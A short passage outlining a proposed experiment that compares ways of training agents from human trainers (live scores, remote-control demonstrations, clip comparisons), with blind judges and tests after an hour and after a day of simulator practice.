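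The researchers would run the experiment on one task that the trainers could do by remote control and one that they couldn't. They would test each agent at the end of the hour, then again after a day of practice in a simulator using whatever it had learned from the trainer. The first test would favour methods that work immediately, and the second would give clip comparisons a fair chance. Judges who didn't know which method had trained each agent would rate its behaviour. If agents trained with live scores did worse than the others on the first test, even on the task that trainers couldn't do themselves, it would be hard to justify asking people for live scores.
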